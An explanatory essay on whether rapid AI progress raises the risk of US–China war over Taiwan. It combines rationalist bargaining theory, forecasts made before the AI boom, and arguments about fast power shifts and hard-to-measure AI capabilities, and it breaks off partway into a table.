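# Does AI Progress Make Great-Power War More or Less Likely? The Arguments, and the Taiwan Forecasts Made Before the AI Boom

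## Why great powers go to war, and what a new technology can change

A great-power war is direct fighting between the armed forces of two or more of the world's strongest states. The two that matter most now are the United States and China, and if they fought, it would most likely be over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, puts the average over the past five centuries at about one great-power war a decade, but counts only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since the Second World War.

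Some argue that rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) makes a great-power war more likely, chiefly because it could shift power between states faster than diplomacy can adjust. Others expect AI to make war less likely through better information and closer monitoring of agreements. A third group thinks that nuclear weapons and ordinary politics will continue to determine whether great powers fight, much as they have since 1945. All three views depend on some idea of why states go to war, so it makes sense to start there.

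### Why a deal should beat a war

Most modern work on why states go to war goes back to the political scientist James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Leaders know before they start a war that it will take lives and money. Whatever division of territory or influence the war ends with, the two sides could have agreed to it beforehand and kept everything the fighting destroyed. Fearon asks why they fight instead.

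Fearon accepts that some leaders are irrational, and that some enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. He thinks both matter in practice, but he asks how war can break out even between two states whose leaders weigh the costs properly.

Two players have $100 to divide. They can keep any split they agree on, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20). Neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight.

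In general, suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states cA and cB. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + cB. The bargaining range lies between those two points. Its width is cA + cB, so higher costs leave more room for a deal. Fearon measures the costs relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares enormously about the prize has a low c even if the war would hurt it badly.

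This makes some familiar explanations of war look incomplete. No world government stops states from attacking each other, and a leader may expect a war to bring more gains than losses. But neither fact explains why the two sides missed a bargain that would have left both better off than fighting.

### Why deals fail anyway

Suppose both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning. Each then values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both players $80. But two sensible governments looking at the same facts should arrive at the same odds. If their odds differ, at least one knows something the other doesn't. Sharing what they know could settle the difference, yet each has reason to exaggerate or hide its strength because it wants a good bargain. Fearon calls this private information with incentives to misrepresent.

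His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved in the previous decade. It could hardly share this with the Russians, because they had no reason to believe it and because explaining the war plan would have let them prepare for it.

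Bluffing also makes it harder to tell what a state is willing to fight for. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A warning is credible only if a state that was bluffing would hesitate to give it. States therefore mobilise troops or stake their reputations in public, but these steps can cause the war they are meant to prevent.

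Fearon had a doubt about part of this account. If hidden military strength were a common cause of war, leaders in a crisis should sometimes take the enemy's refusal to back down as a sign that the enemy is stronger than they thought. He knew of no clear case of this. The difficulty of judging a complicated military balance may cause more wars than hidden strength does.

War is possible even when neither side has secrets. A commitment problem arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a deal later, so a deal that would benefit both sides fails. Fearon pictures two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. States are in a similar position when striking first brings a large military advantage. One may then launch a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the other is about to strike. In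 Fearon's model, no peaceful split can hold if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose war costs each side 10 per cent of the value of what they are disputing, and a state wins 60 per cent of the time if it moves first but 35 per cent if it moves second. The 25-point advantage exceeds the combined costs of 20 per cent, so no split can hold. Fearon doubts that this logic has often caused a war by itself, since Europe's powers had lived in peace before 1914 with the same armies and the same supposed advantage to the attacker. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other mistakes more likely to lead to war.

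In a preventive war, a state looks further ahead than in a pre-emptive one and attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes the two by motive. A state that pre-empts does not want war but feels it has no choice, while a state that acts preventively wants war soon, to avoid a worse one later. *The War of Fog*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial on the legal argument over striking first, classes Israel's attack in 1967 as pre-emption, since Arab forces stood ready to strike, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 as prevention.

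Fearon revises the usual account of preventive war. He argues that a declining state can choose war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not fear an invasion. Germany's leaders in 1914 could expect a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, where their ally Austria was vulnerable. A Russian promise of restraint was not worth making, because nobody could have enforced it and it would obviously have been empty.

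Concessions can create the same problem. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Fearon also considers the possibility that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be shared. He finds this the least convincing of his explanations, because states can nearly always add money or other issues to the bargain, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem too. If one state had a 60 per cent chance of winning such a prize by war, both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds and avoid the fighting. They don't, because the loser of the draw could refuse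 to hand the prize over.

### A declining state's choice, in numbers

Powell's main result is that a large, rapid shift in power underlies all of Fearon's commitment problems. This is obvious for preventive war, but it also holds for pre-emption, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and for strategic territory, because control of the land changes the odds of the next war.

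A small example shows how it works. Take two periods, today and tomorrow, and a prize worth 1 in each. The declining state would win a war today with probability p and a war tomorrow with the lower probability q. Either war would cost it c, once. A war today settles who holds the prize in both periods, so fighting now is worth 2p − c. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it today is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rival is strong and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, just high enough to make war pointless. That offer is q − c, or nothing if c is larger than q. The declining state therefore fights when

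2p − c > 1 + max(0, q − c).

| Odds today (p) | Odds tomorrow (q) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Peace |

In the top row, the rising state has to give up at least nine-tenths of today's prize to keep the peace. It does so because war would hurt it too.

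In the middle row, there is still a deal that both sides prefer to war. If the declining state held 0.6 of the prize in each period, it would end up with 1.2 instead of 1.1. Its rival would end up with 0.8 instead of 0.7, assuming that fighting reduces the rival's total by 0.1, as it does the declining state's. But tomorrow the declining state will have only a one-in-ten chance of winning a war, so its rival will have no reason to give it 0.6. Both governments can see this today, so they go to war even though neither misunderstands the situation.

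In the bottom row, the shift in power is the same and only the cost of war differs. Because c is an expected cost, it can be as low as 0.5 even for a war between nuclear powers. For example, if a conventional war costs 0.1 and carries a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange that would cost ten times the prize, the expected cost is 0.1 + (0.04 × 10) = 0.5.

The condition for war is equivalent to 2p − 1 being greater than both q and c. At p = 0.6, tomorrow's odds and the cost of war must both be below 0.2. If war would cost more than that, the state won't attack however far power shifts. A state with no better than an even chance today never starts a preventive war in this model. A very strong state will attack over a much smaller decline. At p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a fall to 0.7 is enough. The historical pattern is consistent with this, since Levy notes that weaker states rarely start preventive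 wars against stronger ones, though Japan in 1941 is an important exception.

The result depends heavily on who makes tomorrow's offer. If the declining state made it, it could keep q + c, which in the middle row would raise the value of waiting to 1.2 and restore peace. Powell makes the general point that bargaining power helps protect a state against an adverse shift in power. War can still happen in his model of preventive war, where the declining state makes the offer in every one of an infinite number of rounds and fighting destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. If the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, a patient declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d. A shift of just over 11 percentage points is therefore enough to cause an attack if war destroys a tenth of the stakes, but no shift is large enough if war destroys half.

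### What the example omits

These simple models leave out a lot, including that states choose to arm. In the example, the shift in power just happens. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds that when states do choose, the outcome depends on whether a rival can see the military investment. If it is perfectly visible, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it. If a state can arm in secret, it may hope to present its rival with a fait accompli, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Powell's later survey of this line of work, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, raises similar doubts. His condition for war seems to require a very large shift in power, and a state that sees one coming can usually offset part of it by spending more on arms. The models also have only two players, as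 he points out, and a third state that changes sides can shift the odds more than any weapon.

The example assumes that the rival will extract as much as it can, but the declining state often doesn't know whether it will. The article *Hedging for Better Bets* models this uncertainty and concludes that limited containment short of war gives a rising state less to gain from faking goodwill. The rising state's cooperative gestures then become believable, and they can be enough to avert preventive war even when the shift in power is large.

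The example also assumes that armies cost nothing. In Powell's 2006 article, a state may attack simply because deterring its rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship.

Levy cites evidence that leaders take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which would make preventive war more tempting than a simple comparison of expected gains and losses suggests. But elected leaders can leave the consequences of delay to their successors, which makes it less tempting. Great powers have also let some very large shifts in power happen without going to war. Britain did not fight the United States when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack to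 stop either the Soviet Union or China from building nuclear weapons. Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given crisis ends in fighting is partly chance. That seems right, and it means the theory is more useful for identifying what raises or lowers the risk of war than for predicting the year a war will start.

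### Where AI enters

AI could most obviously change the fall from p to q. Levy's survey gives reasons why both the size and the speed of a shift matter. A rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or come to terms. He also singles out sudden jumps in strength, including those from technological breakthroughs, as triggers that ordinary measures of power miss. AI could produce such a jump if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, with each generation speeding up the next. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this might lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state that controlled it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival. In the example, that would put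 q close to zero. Whether this will happen is an open question, but a government could start a preventive war simply because it expected it to.

AI could also make it harder for each side to judge its odds of winning. Satellites can count missiles and aircraft, but AI is much harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could therefore each conclude that they would win. Secret cyberattacks might also leave one of them weaker than it knows, so that it overestimates its own strength, as Russia did in 1904. But AI might instead bring the two governments' estimates closer together if it gathers and weighs information better than human staffs do.

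Nuclear weapons mainly affect the cost of war, and their effect depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state has this capability if some of its weapons would survive the attack, for instance on submarines or mobile land launchers, and someone could still give the order to fire. If only one side has it, that side can hope to escape retaliation by destroying the other's weapons in a first strike. An attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons, rather than its cities, is called a counterforce attack. If both sides have second-strike capability, the attacker would still suffer enormous costs, so the temptation to strike first mostly goes away.

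Anything that let one side find the other's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down every missile fired in reply, would therefore make war more likely, by reducing the damage an attacker expects to suffer and restoring the advantage of striking first. It would turn the bottom row of the table back into the middle one. Some analysts fear that AI could do this, though Fearon argued in a 2025 essay that countermeasures would defeat it. Rendall and colleagues add that the fear alone might make states quicker to use force in a crisis, even if it were groundless.

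The last input is the ability to make promises that others can check. The war in the middle row happens only because the rising state cannot commit itself to restraint. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help to monitor arms control agreements, and might even let countries make binding commitments. Fearon's article describes an older remedy, in which a rising state gives away or limits some of the sources of its new strength so that nobody has cause to attack it. Both depend on the rival being able to see what it is getting. An AI programme consists largely of software, which is easy to copy and hide, so it could be closer to the unseen arming that worries Debs and Monteiro than to the visible kind. Even visible arming is restrained by a threat in their model, where the rising state holds back because its rival can see what it is doing and would go to war over it.

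### Taiwan

In 1949 the Communists won the civil war on the Chinese mainland and the defeated government withdrew to Taiwan, which has run its own affairs ever since and has been a democracy since the 1990s. The People's Republic of China has never ruled the island but regards it as Chinese territory and has not renounced force. The United States moved its diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979. It acknowledges the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it. The Taiwan Relations Act, an American law of the same year, provides for selling the island defensive weapons but does not promise to fight for it. Washington has long deliberately left open whether it would, a policy called strategic ambiguity, which aims to deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence. In Fearon's terms, America's willingness to fight is private information that Washington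 has chosen not to reveal, which creates a risk of misjudgement. Rendall and colleagues observe that the island's disputed status already raises fears of a Sino-American conflict. Since nobody outside Washington, and perhaps nobody inside it, can be sure how America would respond, three events need separate probabilities: a Chinese invasion, a Chinese blockade by sea and air, and a war between China and the United States. Either of the first two could happen without the third, and only the third is a great-power war.

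## War forecasts made before the AI boom

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. By then, many people had put a date or a probability on a great-power war or an attack on Taiwan. Few of them mentioned AI, so their forecasts are a useful starting point. Anyone who adjusts them for AI now runs less risk of counting its effect twice.

### Counting past wars

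The absence of great-power war since 1945 could be partly luck. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether a process that never changed could have produced the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. In his model, a new war starts every 1.91 years on average, and the sizes of wars follow a power law, a distribution in which most values are small and a few are extremely large.

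Clauset simulated many histories by keeping the real starting dates of wars and drawing each war's size at random from the historical record. Nineteen large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths) began between 1823 and 1939, but only five began between 1940 and 2003. Yet about 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the later one. The post-war pattern would have to last roughly another century before a statistician could confidently tell it from chance. Under the same model, the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century, or about 3 per cent in any five years.

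The risk of war may still have fallen after 1945. Large wars are so rare that a modest fall could go unnoticed, and Clauset rules out only a dramatic one. Large wars are also not the same as great-power wars. The Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s was large, but no great powers fought each other in it. A clash that killed 5,000 American and Chinese sailors would be a great-power war but would fall well short of Clauset's threshold.

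The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who also doubted that war is in decline, fitted a model to the same records. According to *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare's page for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the model implies that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. Clare thinks the figure is too high, because it comes from extrapolating to wars more than 100 times the size of the Second World War. Still, most wars stay small, a few grow enormously, and it is hard to tell at the outset which will, and this applies to a war over Taiwan too.

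Clare starts from a rate of about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years, or 2 per cent a year. At that rate, there is a 20 per cent chance of going 80 years without one, so the peace since 1945 is only weak evidence of a change. But Levy's average for the same five centuries was about one a decade, or 10 per cent a year. The chance of 80 years without such a war would then be about one in 4,600, and the evidence for a change would be overwhelming. The two counts presumably differ in which states and wars they include. Anyone who starts from a base rate has to choose what to count, and here that choice matters more than any of the later adjustments.

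Clare lowers the historical rate of major wars to allow for the possibility that they have become less likely, and gets a 45 per cent chance of a major great-power war by 2100. This calculation does not include AI as a factor. A separate estimate gives about a 30 per cent chance, before 2050, of a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. That is about 1.3 per cent a year for all the pairings together. Clare now names AI as one of the reasons to worry about war, but doesn't say how much of the 30 per cent it accounts for.

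Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. On 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4, it gave a 20 per cent chance of a third world war with more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Its median date for the next great-power war was 2048, but that question covers a conflict between any two of the ten biggest military spenders, and an occupation of territory with 250 casualties would count. One essay interpreted a similar result as a 50 per cent chance of a US–China war by 2050. Clare objected to this reading and put the chance of a serious US–China war by 2050 at 10 to 20 per cent.

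### Readiness dates and predictions

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that he thought the threat to Taiwan was "manifest during this decade — in fact, in the next six years" (quoted in Improve the News' *Will China invade Taiwan*). The six years end in March 2027. Davidson gave no probability and did not say that China would invade, but people began to speak of a "Davidson window".

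The window soon became linked to 2027, the centenary of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The CIA believes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by then. ASPI's *Invasion*, a page by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, stresses that this is a deadline for being able to invade, and that Beijing may not do so that year.

*Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024), a Swedish Institute of International Affairs review of ten years of forecasts, found that other officials and scholars went further than Davidson. Their statements are about quite different events.

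| Speaker | Year | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu Kuo-cheng, Taiwan's defence minister | 2021 | China has the ability to invade | By 2025 |
| Robert O'Brien, former US national security adviser | 2021 and 2023 | An invasion could happen | Within two years, both times |
| Admiral Mike Gilday, head of the US Navy | 2022 | A window for invasion could open | As early as 2022 or 2023 |
| Oriana Skylar Mastro, American China scholar | 2022 | Some use of force, "100% chance" | Within five years |
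| General Mike Minihan, US Air Force | 2023 | The United States is at war with China | In 2025 |
| Matt Pottinger, former US deputy national security adviser | 2023 | Invasion, more than 50 per cent | Within ten years |

Only Minihan predicted a great-power war. He called his prediction a "gut" feeling, and the war did not happen. O'Brien's two periods have also passed without an invasion, but he warned that one could happen, and such a warning is almost impossible to prove wrong. In the passages von Sydow quotes, none of the six mentioned AI.

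In their book *Danger Zone* (2022), the political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley gave a fuller argument for expecting trouble in the 2020s. They think China is close to the peak of its power, because its workforce is shrinking, its debts are growing and its neighbours are turning against it. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 were in a similar position, and both risked war before their power declined. They expected the danger to be greatest in the 2020s, when China would have its new weapons but the United States and Taiwan would not yet be ready to counter them.

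This is the logic of preventive war, with China as the declining state. It requires China to expect better than even odds now and worse odds later. But von Sydow found no author convinced that China would win a war with the United States over Taiwan in the short to medium term. Many thought the military balance was still moving in China's favour, which is a reason to wait. The timing is also uncertain, since some who accepted the argument in 2022 put China's peak in the 2030s. Brands and Beckley base their timetable on demography, debt and the military balance, so it would change if AI changed China's growth or military prospects.

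### Experts and superforecasters

In 2021, six superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, estimated the chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2026. Their answers ranged from 8 to 23 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent, according to the British online magazine UnHerd.

They started from a base rate. China had not invaded Taiwan in the roughly 70 years since 1949, which make up 14 periods of five years. If the chance of an invasion had been a half in each period, the chance of none in all 14 would have been about one in 16,000. The record therefore rules out very high probabilities but doesn't establish which low one is right. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives a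 chance of one in 16, or about 6 per cent, for each five-year period. But the superforecasters' question concerned 100 deaths, and fighting over Taiwan's outlying islands in the 1950s killed many more, so the base rate for their question was higher than the one for an invasion.

From there they adjusted upward for China's growing strength and Taiwan's poor choice of weapons, and downward for the risks of a war and the temptation for any Chinese leader to leave it to a successor. They also gave China a 57 per cent chance of winning a war that began before 2026, and a 66 per cent chance if it began between 2031 and 2035. These figures assume that a war has started, and China would be more likely to start one it expected to win. Even so, the rise over time contradicts the idea that China had to act soon. The reasons UnHerd reported did not include AI.

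The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 64 China experts in 2022. According to von Sydow, 9 per cent of them believed that China would try by 2027 to unify with Taiwan through coercion or military force. This figure is the share of experts who expected the event, and the average expert's probability could have been much higher or lower. For the next ten years, 52 per cent thought it at least "likely" that China would use force short of an invasion, and 8 per cent thought an invasion at least "likely". CSIS did not say what probability "likely" stood for, so these answers do not give a numerical forecast.

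Another survey shows how much the wording of the question matters. In 2023 the Teaching, Research and International Policy project asked more than 350 scholars of international relations whether China would use force against Taiwan within a year. Their median probability was between 10 and 19 per cent, but only 6 per cent of them thought that it would happen. Someone who thinks the chance is one in seven could reasonably choose that range and still not expect China to use force, but the two results would give people who read only the headlines very different impressions of the risk.

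The gap between 52 and 8 per cent in the CSIS survey fits von Sydow's review, in which every author who compared a blockade with an invasion thought the blockade more likely. A blockade could be a "quarantine", in which China screens ships and aircraft and turns some away, or it could include missile strikes and naval raids. Most invasion plans also begin with a blockade. Any forecast of "the use of force" therefore mainly covers events that a forecast of invasion leaves out, some of which could still lead to fighting with the United States.

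Forecasts over shorter periods gave lower probabilities. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China execute an acknowledged national military attack* (2022), 126 people forecast the chance of an attack on Vietnam, India or Taiwan within six months. The final crowd forecast was 3.55 per cent, or about 7 per cent a year for the three countries combined. The question counted attacks much smaller than an invasion, but only if the Chinese government admitted to them, and it excluded attacks in territorial waters. A blockade enforced entirely at sea might not have counted.

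### The Metaculus question

Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* opened on 6 May 2022. It applies one definition of invasion across many years and gives a separate probability for each listed year. A listed year means "before 1 January" of that year, so an invasion in the spring of 2028 would come too late for the 2028 entry. The 2022 wording was "before 2025", "before 2030" and so on, and the 2025 entry closed as "no" on 1 January 2025. A companion question, Metaculus' *US Response If China Invades Taiwan 2035*, likewise sets its deadline at 1 January 2035.

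An invasion counts if the Associated Press and the *New York Times* both report that China has launched a full-scale invasion of Taiwan, or if at least 1,000 members of the PLA have deployed to Taiwan to put the main island under Beijing's rule. These rules appear in the companion question, which applies them "in line with our main question". A commenter on Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a prediction market tied to the Metaculus question, quotes the 1,000-person rule from the main question itself. A blockade without a landing doesn't meet the 1,000-person rule, and neither does capturing Kinmen, a Taiwanese island just off the Chinese coast. Either could still count if both news organisations called it a full-scale invasion of Taiwan.

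Metaculus has no community forecast made in 2022 for 2028, because the question originally covered only 2025, 2030 and 2035. Metaculus added 2028 during 2025, and the forecast of 20 per cent at that time already reflected more than two years of news about AI.

In 2022, forecasters gave an invasion a 9 per cent chance before 2025, 25 per cent before 2030 and 39 per cent before 2035. If the yearly risk is constant between the start of 2025 and the start of 2030, these figures imply about a 19 per cent chance of an invasion before 2028. The similarity to the forecast made in 2025 is partly a coincidence, because nearly three years had passed by then without an invasion.

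The forecasters also spread the risk almost evenly over time. Assuming that the forecasts date from the middle of 2022, they imply a hazard rate, meaning the chance of invasion per year given that none has happened yet, of about 3.7 per cent up to 2025, 3.8 per cent from 2025 to 2030 and 4 per cent from 2030 to 2035. If the crowd had believed in a special danger around 2027, the middle figure should stand out, and if it had expected AI to make war steadily more likely, the last should be clearly higher. AI had little effect on the total, if it entered these forecasts at all, perhaps because some forecasters thought it would raise the risk and others thought it would lower it.

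Getting from an invasion to a great-power war takes two more steps. In 2022 forecasters gave a 66 per cent chance that the United States would respond with military force if China invaded Taiwan before 2035. To count, the response had to be a physical attack, not a cyberattack, on Chinese forces, people or infrastructure within a year of the invasion, ordered by the president or a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the United States intervened, they gave a 60 per cent chance that China would attack the United States.

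Multiplying 39 per cent by 66 per cent gives a 26 per cent chance of an American attack on Chinese forces over Taiwan before 2035. Multiplying that by the 60 per cent gives a 15 per cent chance that both sides attack each other. A separate forecast that Clare quotes, from June 2023, put the chance of a US–China war before 2035 at 17 per cent. The similar result is only weak support for the 15 per cent figure, because the two forecasts are a year apart and the second includes wars unrelated to Taiwan. The superforecasters of 2021 thought American involvement more likely. Their median chance that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid was 83 per cent, and they put the chance that American forces would try to sink the invasion fleet at about 75 per cent.

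The final forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023 will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan?* (2022) was 0.1 per cent. Hardly any of 2023 remained by then, so this doesn't conflict with a risk of nearly 4 per cent a year.

### What the forecasters left out

Von Sydow is fairly critical of the forecasts in the Swedish review, but notes that many were not intended as formal forecasts. Most give neither a probability nor a date. None starts from a base rate, and no public study uses a statistical model to estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan. The English-language sources all came from the United States and the Chinese-language ones from Taiwan, and von Sydow could find none from mainland China.

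Another weakness is that the forecasters look almost entirely at military strength and political attitudes. They mostly agree that China could start a war, but disagree about whether it wants to. They say much less about what China would gain or lose economically and diplomatically. Von Sydow found no public work that considers all the main influences on China's decision together. AI is not among the risk factors in the review, the most prominent of which are China's military build-up, its rivalry with the United States and the intentions of its leaders. Taiwan's semiconductors, the chips AI depends on, appear only as a reason a war would be so expensive for the world economy.

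The omission was understandable in 2016 or even 2021. It also means that readers can't simply add AI to these forecasts as another factor. A forecaster who assumed that China's forces would keep improving at the same pace was already making an assumption about military technology, and may have had AI-guided drones in mind without saying so.

Some forecasters thought hard about both AI and war, but treated them separately. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and specialists debated the dangers facing humanity up to 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 1 per cent chance of human extinction by then, and the median specialist 6 per cent. For nuclear catastrophe, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 4 and 8 per cent. A terrible war over Taiwan could still kill far fewer people than that, so these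 figures are a poor guide to its probability. The tournament assessed AI as a separate danger, and the headline numbers don't show how much of the nuclear risk anyone attributed to it.

In February 2023, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the blogger Scott Alexander published predictions for the start of 2028. More than half were about AI. Alexander thought that a slow take-off in AI had probably begun and that the coming years would be very strange, but did not expect a singularity, a point at which AI progress becomes explosive, before 2028. Alexander did not expect an invasion of Taiwan either, and gave no probability for either event. Alexander cited China's debts and ageing population, much the same facts from which Brands and Beckley had predicted a decade of danger, and concluded that China would do badly, with no obvious disaster before 2028. Alexander did not discuss whether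 rapid AI progress might change what Beijing or Washington would do about Taiwan.

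## The case that AI makes great-power war more likely

More recent writers have asked how rapid progress in AI might change what Washington and Beijing would do, and many worry that it could make war more likely. They give several arguments, which don't depend on one another.

### A shift too fast to adjust to

The first worry is that AI will speed up AI research. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. More than half also gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of that point. Many people now expect human-level AI within a decade. A country whose rival got there first would be like Powell's declining state, unable to rely on any deal made today.

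In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this logic to argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of such a programme assume that the first country to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and consider how China would react to an American project close to success. The advantage would be decisive only if it came too suddenly for other countries to catch up and could defeat their nuclear deterrents. China would therefore expect to lose its deterrent for good. Attacking the project might look like the smaller risk, especially if Beijing thought it could keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

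They consider three ways the United States could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. China might not have realised what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide its project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but this requires a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Espionage doesn't strengthen the case for racing either, because if China can steal the research, the United States gains no lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

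Their answer to the first possibility works only for a government that races out of fear, which is how Katzke and Futerman model states. A government that wants to dominate has a reason to race even if its rival isn't paying attention, and Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance".

It therefore matters how much Beijing worries about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think leaders who have never seen it will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Some Chinese military researchers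 already have a narrower fear, that American AI could help find China's nuclear missiles. The *New York Times* found this fear in a review of more than 100 Chinese studies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*.

The premise most open to attack is that AI will shift power quickly. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues, including Fearon, point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change an army. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as industrial technologies did, other countries can probably keep up. This objection is good for ships and missiles, which take years to build, but less convincing for software. Codebreaking in particular could improve very suddenly.

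### Strength that is hard to measure

Codebreaking also shows how hard it is to judge a rival's AI. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

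Other governments have been no more forthcoming. Three days before the statement, American agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Yet the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's cyber security agency learned of the discovery through classified channels. Its chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

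A Chinese military planner therefore knows that Washington has been aware of weaknesses in codes now in use, but not which codes or for how long. The public statements don't suggest that American intelligence has exploited these weaknesses, but the planner can't rule it out. Like Japan with its war plan in 1904, Washington couldn't prove that it had such an advantage without losing it, because China would replace any code it knew to be weak.

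Published research is a poor guide to what a country can do. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Someone who judged American abilities by that publication would have missed the later findings. Chinese abilities are just as hard to judge. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them rated critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. That count doesn't show whether China is ahead of or behind the American companies.

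In this argument, uncertainty leads to war only if both sides are also optimistic about their chances, which is doubtful. In the $100 game, where fighting costs each player $20, a deal becomes impossible only if the players' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent. If fighting costs each of them $50, a deal is always possible, because even a player certain of winning would value the fight at only $50. A government that suspects its enemy of reading its messages should, if anything, be less confident of winning. Rendall and colleagues reply that the danger of miscalculation would be greatest in a crisis, when leaders must make sense of huge amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure.

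### Hopes of a quick victory

Leaders have often been too optimistic when they had a new technology. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an attacker thinks it has found a way to win quickly, and gives these examples:

| War | What the planners relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
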